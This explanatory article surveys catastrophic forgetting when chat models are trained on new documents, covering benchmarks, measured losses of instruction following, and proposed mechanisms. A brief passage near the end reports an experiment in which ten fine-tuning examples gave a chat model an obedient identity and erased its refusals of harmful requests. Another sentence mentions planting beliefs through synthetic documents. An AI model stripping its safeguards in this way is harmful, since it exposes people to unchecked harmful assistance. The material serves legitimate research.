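# Catastrophic forgetting when chat models are fine-tuned on new documents, and mixing in instruction data to prevent it

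## What does it mean to train a chat model on new documents, and what can it forget?

Catastrophic forgetting is a sharp loss of earlier abilities or behaviour when a neural network trains on new data. In large language models, it often happens when someone trains a finished assistant further on plain text, such as company files, news articles or medical documents. The model learns some of the new material but gets worse at doing what its users ask. The usual remedy is to mix in examples of requests and good answers that are unrelated to the new text.

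### From next-token prediction to a chat model

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives every possible next token a probability. In pre-training, developers run the model over a very large text collection and adjust its weights, the numbers that determine its output, so that the tokens that really come next become more probable. Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Static Models*, a survey of how language models go on learning, give the loss that this training minimises for a text of $T$ tokens:

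$$\mathcal{L} = -\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log P(w_t \mid w_1,\dots,w_{t-1})$$

Here $w_t$ is the token at position $t$, and $P$ is the probability the model gave it after reading everything before it. The less likely the model thought a token was, the more that token adds to the sum. With natural logarithms, a token given a probability of 0.5 adds 0.69, and one given a probability of 0.01 adds 4.6.

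This stage produces a base model, which only continues text. Given the words "The capital of the United States is", it supplies a likely continuation. The online RLHF Book's *Instruction Fine-Tuning* chapter explains that the model then keeps going until it produces an end-of-sequence token or runs out of context window, the maximum length of text it can handle. Given a question, it may answer, or it may write more questions, because many web pages are lists of questions.

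Developers make a chat model by training a base model further on instruction data, which consists of pairs of requests and good answers written as conversations. They usually follow this with training on human preferences or automatic rewards. The resulting model still works by continuing a sequence of tokens, as Hugging Face's guide *Chat templates* stresses. Before a conversation reaches the model, software turns it into one long string with control tokens that show who is speaking and where each message stops. In ChatML, an OpenAI format that PyTorch's *ChatMLTemplate* page documents, every turn opens with a start marker and a role (system, user or assistant) and closes with an end marker. The software writes the opening of an assistant turn, and the model continues from there until it produces the end marker. Hugging Face warns that two chat models can use different formats even when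 they share a base model.

A chat model thus stops at the right moment, and answers a question instead of adding to it, by predicting the next token. Further training changes the same weights that produce these behaviors.

Instruction tuning normally keeps the next-token loss but counts only the answer. Chatterjee, Renduchintala and colleagues (2025), in *On the Effect of Instruction Tuning Loss on Generalization*, give the conventional version. For $N$ pairs of a prompt $u_i$ and an answer made up of $n_i$ tokens $a_{i,1}, a_{i,2}$ and so on, it amounts to

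$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{answers}} = -\frac{1}{n_1+\dots+n_N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\sum_{t=1}^{n_i}\log P(a_{i,t} \mid u_i, a_{i,1},\dots,a_{i,t-1})$$

The model reads the prompt, but the training loss conventionally counts only errors in predicting the response. It doesn't have to. Chatterjee and colleagues trained 525 models, varying how much prompt and response tokens counted in the loss. The conventional setting did not have the best average score in any of the 15 combinations of model and dataset, and counting all tokens equally was best in one. In many cases, training on the prompts alone still made the model follow instructions better than the base model did.

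### Documents as training data, and why anyone uses them on a finished model

Training a chat model on new documents uses the pre-training loss unchanged, with every token as a target. The documents, such as news stories, are plain text with no user turn, assistant turn or end-of-answer marker. Researchers call the procedure continued pre-training or, in some pipelines, mid-training. In a typical case, *Balancing Continuous Pre-Training and Instruction Fine-Tuning* (Jindal, Badrinath and colleagues, 2024) used about two million news articles from December 2023 to September 2024, averaging 650 tokens each. It packed them into sequences of 4,096 tokens and used attention masks to keep each article from affecting predictions in its neighbours.

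One reason for such training is that a model's knowledge stops roughly where its training data stop, and models for public use have to stay current, as Jindal and colleagues point out. They chose articles too recent to be in the training data of any of their models. The other common reason is to add private knowledge. *On-Policy Distillation*, an October 2025 report from the AI company Thinking Machines, describes building an internal assistant with knowledge of the company's own documents. Those documents are not in any pre-trained model's training data, so a model of any size can only guess at their contents. The report starts from Qwen3-8B, an open-weight chat model, whose weights anyone can download. Alignment researchers also use this procedure in synthetic document fine-tuning, where they train a model on machine-written documents that presuppose a chosen claim, so that the model comes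 to treat the claim as true.

Jindal and colleagues recommend training the base model on the documents and doing the instruction tuning afterwards, rather than training the chat model directly. But somebody then has to repeat the instruction tuning. Jindal and colleagues report that the Llama 3 chat model used 10 million hand-annotated examples, and they note that the developers of Llama and Qwen have not released their instruction datasets. Thinking Machines adds that post-training often depends on proprietary data and reward models, which most practitioners outside frontier laboratories do not have. Outsiders can therefore often get the good behaviour only from the finished chat model.

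The pre-training data are mostly unavailable too. *What Carries Forward?* (Islam and Zaman, 2026) audited the public documentation of 41 language model releases. Of the 27 with open weights but limited access to development materials, none met the audit's criterion for replicating the data, and one met the criterion for disclosing public datasets. All 14 releases from more open projects, such as OLMo, met the replicability criterion. This lack of data limits what can be done about forgetting, because the most direct defence is to train the model on its old data again.

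### Catastrophic forgetting and the idea of rehearsal

Researchers recognised the problem long before there were chat models. In 1989 the psychologists Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen trained a small neural network on the 17 single-digit sums that involve adding one until it got them all right, then trained it on the 17 sums that involve adding two. According to *Catastrophic forgetting in connectionist networks* (French, 1999), accuracy on the old sums fell from 100% to 20% within one to five rounds of training on the new ones, to 1% five rounds later, and to zero by round 15. In the human experiments that McCloskey and Cohen had in mind, by contrast, people who learned new partners for familiar nonsense syllables lost the old pairings gradually.

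Ratcliff (1990), in *Connectionist models of recognition memory*, found the same rapid loss of well-learned material in models of memory. As learning went on, the models also did not steadily improve at telling studied items from unstudied ones, and sometimes got worse. French traces the forgetting to the networks' use of a single set of shared weights to store everything. This sharing is why they generalise well, but it also means that adjusting the weights for a new item disturbs the old ones.

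Two findings from that period are relevant to language models. Hetherington and Seidenberg showed that a network that seemed to have lost old associations could often relearn them very quickly, so a failed test did not prove that the information was gone. Later work found more severe loss in some cases. McRae and Hetherington reported that interference disappeared if a network had first trained on a random sample from a well-structured domain. This gave some reason to hope that pre-training on vast amounts of text would protect language models from forgetting. For some abilities, that hope was close to correct, as *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale* (2025) found only low-to-moderate forgetting after continued pre-training on specialised domains.

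The early remedy was rehearsal, or mixing some old examples in with the new ones. French reviews several ways of choosing the old examples, all of which reduced forgetting. In 1995 Anthony Robins handled the case where the old examples no longer exist. He fed random inputs to the trained network, recorded its outputs, and mixed these made-up pairs into the new training data. The pairs approximated what the network had learned, and rehearsing them also reduced forgetting, though less than rehearsing the original examples did.

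Researchers who work on language models now more often use the term "replay" for adding data from an earlier training stage, or similar data, to the current stage. Mixing in instruction data and mixing in general web text are both kinds of replay. The instruction share is the fraction of the mixture that is instruction data, and it depends on whether the mixture is measured in examples or tokens. If a mixture contains a thousand conversations of 300 tokens each and a thousand documents of 3,000 tokens each, the instruction share is 50% by examples and about 9% by tokens.

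Robins's trick has a modern counterpart as well. Thinking Machines took requests from Tulu 3, a public instruction dataset, and had Qwen3-8B answer them before training that same model on company documents. Answers of this kind are self-generated data, or "on-policy" data in most papers. The aim is to hold the model near its original behaviour, and KL divergence measures how near it stays:

$$D(p \,\|\, q) = \sum_x p(x)\log\frac{p(x)}{q(x)}$$

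The divergence is zero when the distributions $p$ and $q$ are identical. Suppose that at one point in an answer the original model would stop with probability 0.9 and continue with probability 0.1, and that after document training stopping and continuing are equally likely. The divergence is 0.37 with the original model as $p$ and 0.51 with the new model as $p$, so one has to specify which model is $p$. On-policy distillation, a method for restoring lost behaviour, reduces the divergence directly by training the model on its own outputs while a fixed teacher model scores every token. LoRA also aims to keep the divergence small, but it does so by limiting how the model can change. It leaves the original weights fixed and trains small added matrices.

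### Knowledge, skill and behaviour

A chat model can forget knowledge, skills or behaviour, and these losses are easy to confuse in a benchmark score. Knowledge is information the model can retrieve, such as the capital of a country. Skill is the ability to work something out, such as the answer to a school mathematics problem. Behaviour is how the model responds to a user's message, including whether it answers at all, keeps to the requested format and length, and stops when it has finished.

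According to *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale*, base models can contain knowledge but often need carefully worded prompts to produce it, whereas instruction-tuned models produce it when asked plainly. The paper suggests that instruction tuning likely raises some benchmark scores by making existing knowledge easier to access.

A model can also forget behaviour while keeping most of its knowledge. *InstructReplay* (2026) shows this clearly, although it trained three chat models on 9,600 short question-and-answer pairs from two specialist domains rather than on plain documents. The training answers averaged about 30 tokens, compared with about 340 for the original models' answers to general requests, and after training the models gave terse answers to all kinds of requests. On BIG-Bench Hard, a set of difficult reasoning tasks, the share of replies from which the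 scoring program could extract no answer rose from 6% to 45%. Much of the apparent loss of reasoning skill was therefore a change in how the models replied. When the researchers instead compared the probabilities the models gave to each option of a multiple-choice question, they found a much smaller loss of knowledge.

For document training this means that a test of facts can come back nearly clean from a model that has become a poor assistant.

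### How IFEval checks whether a model follows instructions

*Instruction-Following Evaluation for Large Language Models* (Zhou, Lu and colleagues, 2023) introduced IFEval, the test used most often in this field. It has 541 prompts, each with one or more instructions that a simple program can verify. There are 25 types of instruction, including minimum and maximum word counts, required or forbidden keywords, all-lowercase text, a set number of bullet points, and output in JSON, a structured data format. For example, one prompt asks who built the first artificial ice rink and adds "Use less than 487 words", which the program checks by counting the words in the answer.

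Strict scoring checks the model's reply exactly as written. If the user wants an email to end with a given phrase and the model puts that phrase in bold, the reply fails because the formatting symbols spoil the match. Loose scoring therefore tries eight versions of each reply, with and without its first line, its last line and its bold or italic markers, and accepts the reply if any version passes. *Effectively Controlling Reasoning Models through Thinking Intervention* (2025) gives the example of correct JSON after a line such as "Sure, here is the answer:", which fails the strict check but passes the loose one. Loose scoring can also pass replies that should fail, such as one that exceeds its word limit only until the first line is removed. Zhou and colleagues treat it as a complement to the strict score.

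Each kind of scoring also has two levels. The instruction-level score is the share of individual instructions followed, while the prompt-level score is the share of prompts for which the reply follows every instruction. In late 2023, GPT-4 scored 83.6% on the strict instruction-level measure and 76.9% at the strict prompt level. Papers do not all report the same score, so their figures are not always comparable.

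A model without instruction training still scores above zero on IFEval. Jindal and colleagues measured a strict prompt-level score of 9.1% for the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 base model and 35.3% for its chat version. Some instructions are presumably easy to satisfy by accident, such as a ban on commas when the reply is one short sentence. IFEval also doesn't check whether a reply is correct, so one that names the wrong builder of the ice rink gets full marks if it stays under 487 words.

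## How much instruction following is lost when nothing is mixed in?

Jindal and colleagues measured how much the Llama 3 chat model keeps of its IFEval advantage over its base model after training on documents. They trained the 8-billion-parameter chat model on recent news, with no instruction data mixed in, and tested it after 100 million, 500 million and 1 billion tokens. All scores are percentages.

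| Test | Before training | 100 million tokens | 500 million tokens | 1 billion tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval, strict, prompt level | 35.3 | 29.2 | 26.8 | 22.6 |
| IFEval, loose, prompt level | 41.8 | 34.2 | 33.6 | 28.1 |
| MMLU | 63.8 | 66.0 | 65.4 | 65.5 |
| MMLU-Pro | 39.7 | 36.4 | 35.8 | 35.5 |
| GSM8K, strict | 75.0 | 65.4 | 59.7 | 55.4 |
| GSM8K, flexible | 75.1 | 69.2 | 68.1 | 68.0 |

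MMLU consists of multiple-choice questions on 57 subjects, and MMLU-Pro is a harder version that needs more reasoning. GSM8K is a set of school math word problems.

The original model followed every instruction in 191 of the 541 IFEval prompts. After training on a billion tokens, it did so in 122. It lost about half of its advantage over the base model, and almost half of that loss came in the first 100 million tokens. The loose score, which ignores stray opening lines and bold type, fell slightly further than the strict score, so these formatting differences don't explain the loss.

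Jindal and colleagues also trained the base model on the same news, as a control and as the starting point for a repair that works by adding weights. Its IFEval score stayed between 8.7% and 9.8%, and its MMLU-Pro score rose from 34.5% to 35.5%. The chat model's MMLU-Pro score fell to 35.5%, so it no longer scored higher than the base model on that test.

Jindal and colleagues don't report the learning rate, which sets how far each training step moves the weights. They also didn't test whether the models had learned the news, so we can't compare the loss with what the training achieved. The score of 35.3% is also low for a chat model. They used EleutherAI's evaluation harness, which applies a model's chat template only if the user asks for it, and they don't mention using one. If they left it out, the scores measure how the model handles text without chat formatting, and the loss in a conversation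 that uses the template could be smaller or larger.

### Why the multiple-choice scores held up

The harness scores MMLU by giving the model a question with four options and comparing the probabilities of the letters A to D as the next token, so the model doesn't have to write a reply, keep to a format or stop. Jindal and colleagues also put five solved questions before each new one to show what kind of answer should follow. IFEval has no solved examples, and the model has to write the whole reply.

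Each GSM8K reply is scored in two ways, which helps to separate loss of skill from changes in format. Strict scoring accepts an answer only in the format of the solved examples, while flexible scoring takes the last number in the reply. The two scores were almost equal before training. After a billion tokens, the strict score had fallen by 19.6 points and the flexible score by 7.1, so nearly two-thirds of the apparent loss in mathematics came from formatting. The 7.1-point drop may also overstate the loss of skill, because flexible scoring rejects a reply that gives the right answer followed by another number.

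The base model's strict GSM8K score also fell, from 49.2% to 39.0%, while its flexible score fell only from 49.6% to 47.1%. Training on news apparently made both versions worse at copying an answer format from examples, so the loss of format is not purely a loss of assistant behaviour.

The gap between written replies and multiple-choice scores was even wider in *InstructReplay*, where training on short questions and answers lowered IFEval scores by 44.9 points on average and MMLU by 0.4. Terse replies didn't cause all the failures, since the pass rate fell by 11 points for instructions about length but by 55 or more for those that required a particular structure or specific content. *Tune for Retention, Not Just Gain* (2026), a study of supervised fine-tuning, likewise found that most of the drop in earlier abilities was on tests in which the model generates its answer, including IFEval,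 code and mathematics.

The steady MMLU score is good evidence that the model retains most of its knowledge and that a suitable prompt can elicit it. It is weaker evidence that the model retains any particular fact, because the score stays the same if the model forgets one answer and learns another.

### Does the finding of mild forgetting conflict with this?

*Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale* gets around the problem of averages by comparing a model's answers question by question. Its measure starts from $F$, the share of questions that the model got right before training and wrong afterwards, and subtracts the share that guessing alone would produce:

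$$F_{\text{true}} = \max\left(F - \frac{1-\bar{a}_{\text{pre}}}{k-1}\,(1-\bar{a}_{\text{post}}),\; 0\right)$$

Here $k$ is the number of options, and $\bar{a}_{\text{pre}}$ and $\bar{a}_{\text{post}}$ are the accuracies before and after training. If a model scores 60% both times on four-option questions, it should get about 5% of all questions right by luck before training and wrong afterwards.

On this measure, the Qwen2.5-Coder models, which Alibaba made by training its general Qwen2.5 models further on code, forgot between 6.4% and 8.0% of the questions. The mathematics model, Qwen2.5-Math, forgot 12.9% overall and 20.0% in the liberal arts. The 7-billion-parameter Coder model lost 7.6% but also gained 6.2%, so its average score would hide most of the forgetting.

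These models were base models both before and after the extra training, so they had no chat-model behaviour to lose. The researchers tested them on multiple-choice questions, with solved examples in the prompt to show the format, rather than on IFEval. The closest comparison in Jindal and colleagues' work is therefore the Llama 3 base model, which also changed little on most tests. The two studies are compatible because this study measures how knowledge changes in base models, while Jindal and colleagues also measure the behaviour of a chat model.

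*Mapping Post-Training Forgetting* reports some evidence of lost behaviour. The apparent forgetting became large when the researchers replaced the solved examples with a chat template. For example, a Coder model asked who the president of the United States was might respond and then continue with code, often with answers embedded in it, so the scoring program had trouble finding the intended answer. The researchers attributed this to weaker instruction following and knowledge that was harder to draw out.

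Even the mild result on knowledge may not hold for training with nothing mixed in, because the researchers compared finished models that Alibaba had released and did not control what went into the training data. In *Replay on Demand* (2026), continued pre-training of base models without replay lowered scores in all four groups of abilities tested, with a drop of about 10 points in reasoning and mathematics in one comparison.

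### Measurements on newer chat models

In a more recent test, *Mitigating Catastrophic Forgetting in Target Language Adaptation of LLMs via Source-Shielded Updates*, Yamaguchi, Morishita and colleagues (2025) trained a finished chat model on plain text. They trained a separate copy of OLMo 2 Instruct, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, on 200 million tokens in each of five languages that are rare in its training data: Nepali, Kyrgyz, Amharic, Hausa and Igbo. They then tested the models in English.

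Updating all the weights lowered the average strict prompt-level IFEval score from 67.5% to 45.6% for the 7-billion-parameter model and from 76.3% to 44.8% for the 13-billion-parameter model. MMLU fell by about 4 points for the smaller model and 2 points for the larger. Safety scores fell from 85.1% to 79.7% for the smaller model and from 82.1% to 73.7% for the larger. Thinking Machines saw a bigger IFEval loss in Qwen3-8B, from 85% to 45%, after training it on company documents alone.

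Part of the damage in the OLMo models may be specific to training in another language. Yamaguchi and colleagues also tried methods that update only some of the weights, and the resulting 7-billion-parameter models sometimes answered English requests in a mixture of languages, in 16.9% of replies with one method. When asked how to look after a wooden table, a model trained on Igbo began in English and drifted into Igbo. Training on English news or company documents wouldn't cause this failure, though it could make a model's answers closer in style to those documents.

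The loss also varies across models and texts. In *IKnow*, Zhang, Mai and Flek (2025) trained two small chat models on plain passages, then asked the models questions about those passages and scored the replies by their overlap with reference answers. For Llama 3.2 3B, training on 3,000 articles reduced the score from 34.7 to 0.2, while training on 50 scientific papers barely changed it, from 39.5 to 39.4. Qwen3 1.7B changed little in either case. Zhang and colleagues ran each experiment once and chose a learning rate separately for each case, so Llama's drop to 0.2 could be one unstable run, but it does show that a model can become useless at answering questions about passages it has just been trained on.

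### The amount of text

Models generally lose more instruction following as they train on more document text, but the rate differs a lot between studies. Llama 3 lost 13 points on strict IFEval after training on a billion tokens of news, whereas the smaller OLMo 2 model lost 22 points after training on one-fifth as much foreign-language text. The models, texts and starting scores all differ, so a developer can't predict the loss from the token count alone.

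Yamaguchi and colleagues also trained the 7-billion-parameter model on only 20 million tokens of Igbo. Its IFEval score fell slightly, from 67.5% to 64.5%, but its AlpacaEval 2.0 score fell from 32.6% to 17.1%. AlpacaEval 2.0 estimates how often a judge prefers the model's replies to GPT-4's, adjusted for length. Its GSM8K score fell from 79.6% to 68.5%. A short run can make a model considerably worse at open-ended requests even if it still follows most instructions that a program can check.

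### The learning rate

A high learning rate seems to make forgetting worse, although most of the evidence comes from other kinds of training. *Tune for Retention, Not Just Gain* reports a learning rate threshold above which forgetting becomes catastrophic. With suitable settings, the models made similar gains on the new task with little or no forgetting. Lowering the rate too far reduced those gains, and adding a third pass over the data at a lower rate did not fully match the gains from two passes at a higher one.

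In two studies, lower learning rates preserved more of a model's earlier abilities even when the models had learned the new data equally well. *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining* (2026) compares four 1-billion-parameter models fine-tuned on instruction data at equal training loss, and reports that those trained at higher rates had less general ability left. Marek, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Forgetting in Language Models*, found the same with plain text when they trained very small models on English and then on Spanish until each reached the same Spanish loss. Lower rates in the second stage preserved more English, but with diminishing returns, and halving the rate roughly doubled the number of steps needed.

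*Time-Incremental Continued Pretraining of LLMs* (2026) trains Gemma-3-1B at nine learning rates, from 0.000001 to 0.0003. Scores on questions about news events peaked at 0.00003 and were much lower at the highest rate, but general-capability scores kept rising with the rate. This doesn't rule out a loss of instruction following, because MMLU also rose in Jindal and colleagues' chat model while IFEval fell.

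### The size of the model

An influential early result was that larger models forget more. In *An Empirical Study of Catastrophic Forgetting in Large Language Models*, Luo, Yang and colleagues (2023) trained the BLOOMZ models on five instruction tasks in turn, such as simplifying text and writing headlines, rather than on plain documents. The average relative loss on MMLU over the five stages was 9.5% for the 1.1-billion-parameter model and 18.4% for the 7.1-billion-parameter model.

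The starting scores explain much of this. During training, the small model's MMLU score fell from 27.2% to 23.8%, while the large one's fell from 33.1% to 25.6%. Random guessing gives 25%, so the small model started only about 2 points above that. Luo and colleagues suggest that larger models lost more because they started higher and ended at about the same level. In a separate test, they mixed 10,000 general instruction examples into the training of LLaMA-7B. Its score on the humanities part of MMLU fell from 34.7% to 30%, compared with 26.8% without those examples.

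Newer work on knowledge, by contrast, mostly finds that larger models forget less. The figures in *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting* imply that the 3-billion-parameter Coder model lost about 13% of its predecessor's knowledge, and the 32-billion-parameter one about 9%. Marek and colleagues compared models that predicted their original training text equally well, and the larger ones forgot less when trained on something new. Their explanation is that a small model trained on an enormous amount of text has little spare capacity, so it has to overwrite something to learn more. They tested this on models far smaller than current assistants, and measured how well the models predicted text rather than how they behaved in conversation.

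Larger models had no clear advantage in instruction following in the OLMo 2 results. The 13-billion-parameter model started well ahead of the 7-billion-parameter one on IFEval and finished slightly behind it. The average relative loss over four tests of chat, instruction following and mathematics was about the same, at 32.3% for the larger model and 34.1% for the smaller.

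## Why does training on documents erase behaviour that the documents never mention?

The Llama 3 chat model lost over a third of its IFEval score after training on news articles. Neither the articles nor the training loss contained anything about how to answer a user. The gradient of the loss shows how to change each weight to make the document tokens more probable, and it doesn't account for the effect on the model's replies to requests. Those replies depend on the same weights, so training makes changes that improve the prediction of documents even if they make the replies worse.

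### A network with two weights

A network with only two weights can show the problem. Its output is $w_1x_1 + w_2x_2$, where $x_1$ stands for what conversations and documents have in common, such as English grammar, and $x_2$ stands for something found only in conversations. The chat input $(1,1)$ should give 1, and the document input $(1,0)$ should give 0.

The network starts at $w = (1,0)$, which is right for the chat input but gives 1 for the document. With half the squared error as the loss, training on the document alone gives

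$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{doc}} = \tfrac{1}{2}(w_1\cdot 1 + w_2\cdot 0 - 0)^2 = \tfrac{1}{2}w_1^2, \qquad \nabla\mathcal{L}_{\text{doc}} = (w_1,\,0)$$

Each step shrinks $w_1$ but doesn't change $w_2$, because $x_2$ is zero in the document. At a learning rate of 0.5, $w_1$ goes from 1 to 0.5, then 0.25, and so on towards 0. The chat answer is $w_1 + w_2$, so it also falls from 1 towards 0.

The weights $(0,1)$ would have given the right output for both inputs. But the document loss is zero whenever $w_1$ is zero, whatever the value of $w_2$, so minimising it doesn't favour $(0,1)$ over $(0,0)$. A lower learning rate would slow the forgetting but not prevent it.

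In a network of this kind, one training step on a document input $d$ changes the answer to a chat input $c$ by

$$-\eta \times (\text{error on } d) \times (d_1c_1 + d_2c_2)$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate. The last bracket measures how much the two inputs overlap. If they had nothing in common, it would be zero and the chat answer would not move.

Thinking Machines found that training a model on raw documents also made it worse at answering questions. One might expect the training to change the model's behaviour only on inputs similar to the documents, because a large language model has far more weights than it needs to tell two inputs apart. Thinking Machines considered this possibility but did not see it in practice.

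Wang, Shang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Understanding Continual Factual Knowledge Acquisition of Language Models*, reach a related result for a one-layer transformer that learns facts. In their analysis, penalties on changing the weights alter how fast the model converges but not what it converges to, so the tendency to forget remains. Replaying old data does change what it converges to. The analysis relies on strong simplifications, such as linear attention, but their experiments with multi-layer models agreed with its predictions.

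The gradient argument explains why nothing protects chat behaviour, but not what goes wrong inside the model. Researchers have proposed several answers.

### Does the model forget how to stop?

Document training gives a model no practice in ending a reply, because plain documents lack the marker that closes each chat turn. The model computes a score $z_j$ for every possible next token $j$ and converts the scores into probabilities $p_j$. When the token that really comes next is $y$, the gradient for every other token is

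$$\frac{\partial \ell}{\partial z_j} = p_j \qquad (j \neq y)$$

Training therefore lowers the score of each token that did not come next, in proportion to the probability the model gave it. The end marker never comes next in a document, so every step lowers its score. The reduction is negligible in the middle of a news story, because the model gives the marker almost no probability there. It is larger where the text reads like a finished answer, which is where a chat model should output the marker.

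A model's benchmark score can fall sharply when training omits the signal to stop writing. Li, Yuan and Xu (2026), in *Data and Evaluation Closed-Loop for Model Capability Enhancement*, describe a model at the Chinese company Baidu whose score on BIG-Bench Hard fell from 47.3 to 25.1 during continued pre-training, while nearly all its other scores improved. The model often gave the correct answer and then kept writing. The researchers found that their training pipeline had accidentally left the end-of-sequence token, which marks where a text ends, out of the loss. After they put it back and trained on the same data, the model scored 66.4.

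The experiment changed only the loss on that token, so it is good causal evidence that a model can appear to lose its reasoning when it has only lost the ability to stop. But it used a checkpoint in a pre-training pipeline rather than a finished assistant, so we can't infer from it how much of the IFEval loss has the same cause. Sorting IFEval failures by type would help, because a reply that runs on would break a maximum word count or spoil a JSON object but still pass a minimum word count or include a required keyword.

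In *Examining Forgetting in Continual Pre-training of Aligned Large Language Models*, Li and Lee (2024) found a similar symptom in a real chat model. They trained Llama-2-7b-chat on a billion tokens of Traditional Chinese text and prompted it with 2,000 sentences from TED talks in English and Chinese. They measured repetition as the share of four-token sequences in the prompt and output that were duplicates.

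| Model | English prompts | Chinese prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 base model | 84% | 80% |
| Chat model before document training | 8% | 10% |
| Chat model after document training | 14% | 55% |

On Chinese prompts, document training took the chat model more than halfway back to the base model's level of repetition. Its MMLU score rose from 46.6% to 49.1%, so it had not lost its general knowledge.

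The much smaller change on English prompts fits the idea that damage depends on overlap with the new text, but the language of the replies may also explain it. The original chat model replied to 99% of the Chinese prompts in English, whereas the retrained model replied to 84% of them in Chinese, a language in which it had probably had little practice as an assistant.

*The Future of Facts* (2026) also hints that format matters. Training chat models on single sentences without a chat template strongly degraded their instruction following. The researchers then wrapped each sentence as a user message and never used the assistant turn. This kept the models training on the chat format, but it also marked the new text as something a user writes, and either effect could have helped.

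### An ability that survives but is no longer triggered

Suhas Kotha, Jacob Springer and Aditi Raghunathan explain forgetting through what they call implicit inference, in which a model infers its task from the prompt and then carries it out. They argue that fine-tuning can disrupt the inference while leaving the ability intact. Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026) note in *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic* that a different prompt can bring back an ability that seemed lost, which is one reason to believe this explanation.

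The account has a simple mathematical form. If $x$ is the prompt, $y$ the reply and $\theta$ the task, then

$$P(y \mid x) = \sum_{\theta} P(y \mid x, \theta)\,P(\theta \mid x)$$

Suppose a model gives a good reply 90% of the time when it treats a prompt as a request, and 10% of the time when it treats the prompt as text to continue. If it recognises 95% of requests, it replies well to 86% of all requests. If document training reduces the recognition rate to 30%, it replies well to only 34%, even though it still replies well to 90% of the requests it recognises.

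Jiang, Jiang and colleagues (2025) tested this idea in *Unlocking the Power of Function Vectors for Characterizing and Mitigating Catastrophic Forgetting* by changing a model's activations, the numbers it computes while processing a prompt. They trained chat models on sequences of instruction tasks. For each task, they computed a "function vector" by summing the average outputs of the ten attention heads that had the largest effect on the task.

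Jiang and colleagues conclude that new functions overshadow old ones rather than overwrite them. In one experiment, inserting the function vector of an old ability raised the score on HellaSwag, a test of common sense, by 7.3 points on average. This should not have helped if training had destroyed the ability. Subtracting the vector of the newly learned task also helped, and in one case raised the HellaSwag score from 39.5 to 49.1.

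The recovery was only partial. The result reported for the insertions is the best from five layers, which makes the effect look larger than it would at a layer fixed in advance. The models had learned new instruction tasks rather than plain documents.

In *Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models*, Zheng, Cai and colleagues (2025) gave the phenomenon its usual name, "spurious forgetting", meaning a loss of performance without a matching loss of knowledge. They attribute it to a decline in "task alignment", the model's ability to apply what it knows to a particular task.

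To know exactly what a model had learned, researchers invented people with birthdays, universities, employers and other attributes. They pre-trained the model on statements about 100,000 of these people, then trained it to answer questions about them. When they next trained it to answer questions about 20,000 new people, its accuracy on the old questions fell from nearly 100% to about 10% within the first 150 steps.

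Zheng and colleagues then retrained copies of the model on half of the old questions for one pass and tested them on the other half. Accuracy returned to nearly 100% for copies taken during those first 150 steps, and to 96% for copies taken at the end of the stage. The early weight changes lay in nearly the same directions as the changes that had taught the model to answer the old questions, while later changes lay in very different directions, especially in the lower layers. The researchers conclude that the first steps undid the earlier task alignment and that the model learned the new facts afterwards.

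### What quick recovery shows

Zheng and colleagues' recovery experiment is convincing evidence that the model still had the old facts. An invented person's birthday is arbitrary, so a model can't work it out from other people's birthdays. If the model had lost the facts, retraining it on half of the questions would not have taught it to answer the rest correctly.

Quick recovery of a behaviour is weaker evidence that the network kept it, because a behaviour can be easy to learn from scratch. In the two-weight example, document training ends at $(0,0)$, where nothing remains of the old solution. Yet one step on the chat input at a learning rate of 0.5 moves the weights to $(0.5, 0.5)$ and gives the correct chat answer of 1. The same step damages the new learning by changing the output for the document from 0 to 0.5.

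The same doubt applies to a safety experiment by Zheng and colleagues. They trained Llama-2-7B-Chat on ten examples that gave it a new, fully obedient identity, and its safety score fell from 100% to 0%. They then trained it on ten harmful requests paired with refusals written by the original model, and the score rose to about 99%. The score measures only how often the model resists harmful requests, so a model that had learned to refuse everything would score just as well.

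A better test would use the same ten refusals to train a model that had never had safety training. If the retrained chat model learned to refuse much faster than that model and still helped with harmless requests, that would be good evidence that it had kept some of its safety training. Researchers would need the same comparison to interpret recovery on IFEval, including the recovery Thinking Machines achieved with on-policy distillation.

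Even if there is clear evidence that an ability survives in the weights, someone talking to the model before the repair can't use it.

### A shift shared by all the old answers

Palit and colleagues explain more precisely what hides old knowledge. They trained a small transformer on two sets of invented people, A and B, whose attributes came from separate lists. For example, the people in A and B came from different cities. They then trained it on new people whose attributes all came from B's list.

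Recall of the facts about A collapsed before the model had learned the new facts. That recall then partly recovered, although the training data contained nothing about A, and finally declined slowly. Recall of B remained mostly intact.

Their explanation starts from a simpler network, which represents each fact by a vector

$$k_i = \sqrt{\alpha}\,\mu + \sqrt{1-\alpha}\,e_i$$

The part $\mu$ is common to all facts, $e_i$ is specific to fact $i$, and $\alpha$ sets how much the facts have in common. When the network trains on the new facts, its internal representation $h_a$ of an old fact moves at a rate of approximately

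$$\dot{h}_a \approx -\alpha\,\bar{\delta}$$

where $\bar{\delta}$ is the average gradient of the loss over the new facts. The formula contains nothing specific to the old fact, so all the old representations move together, and they move faster when the facts have more in common. This is the overlap effect from the two-weight example. All the new answers come from B's list, so the shift favours B's list even for questions about A. The old facts are still distinct from one another, but the wrong answers now outscore the right ones.

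The recovery depends on normalisation, a step that rescales each representation to a fixed size. As the common shift grows, the part specific to each fact therefore shrinks. At first this doesn't hurt performance on the new facts, because their specific parts still lead to wrong answers. Once the model has learned the new facts, the shift weakens parts that now lead to right answers, so further training reduces the shift and the model can recall the old facts again. Meanwhile, small changes specific to each fact accumulate and cause the slow decline.

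To test the explanation in the transformer, Palit and colleagues averaged the change in the scores of possible answers across the old facts about each attribute, then subtracted that average from the scores. The collapse disappeared and only the slow decline remained.

They then trained OLMo 2 1B, a pre-trained model, on documents stating new facts. Recall of older facts collapsed and then recovered when the new facts were random attributes of invented people, but it never recovered when they were the manufacturers of real products. A car model hints at a carmaker, so the common shift kept helping the model predict the new answers, and training therefore did not reverse it.

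In both cases, removing a single direction from the change in each weight matrix undid most of the collapse. Removing a random direction of the same size had no effect. The successful edit also weakened recall of the new facts. However, once the model had partly learned those facts, an edited model recalled more old facts than an unedited model that was equally accurate on the new ones.

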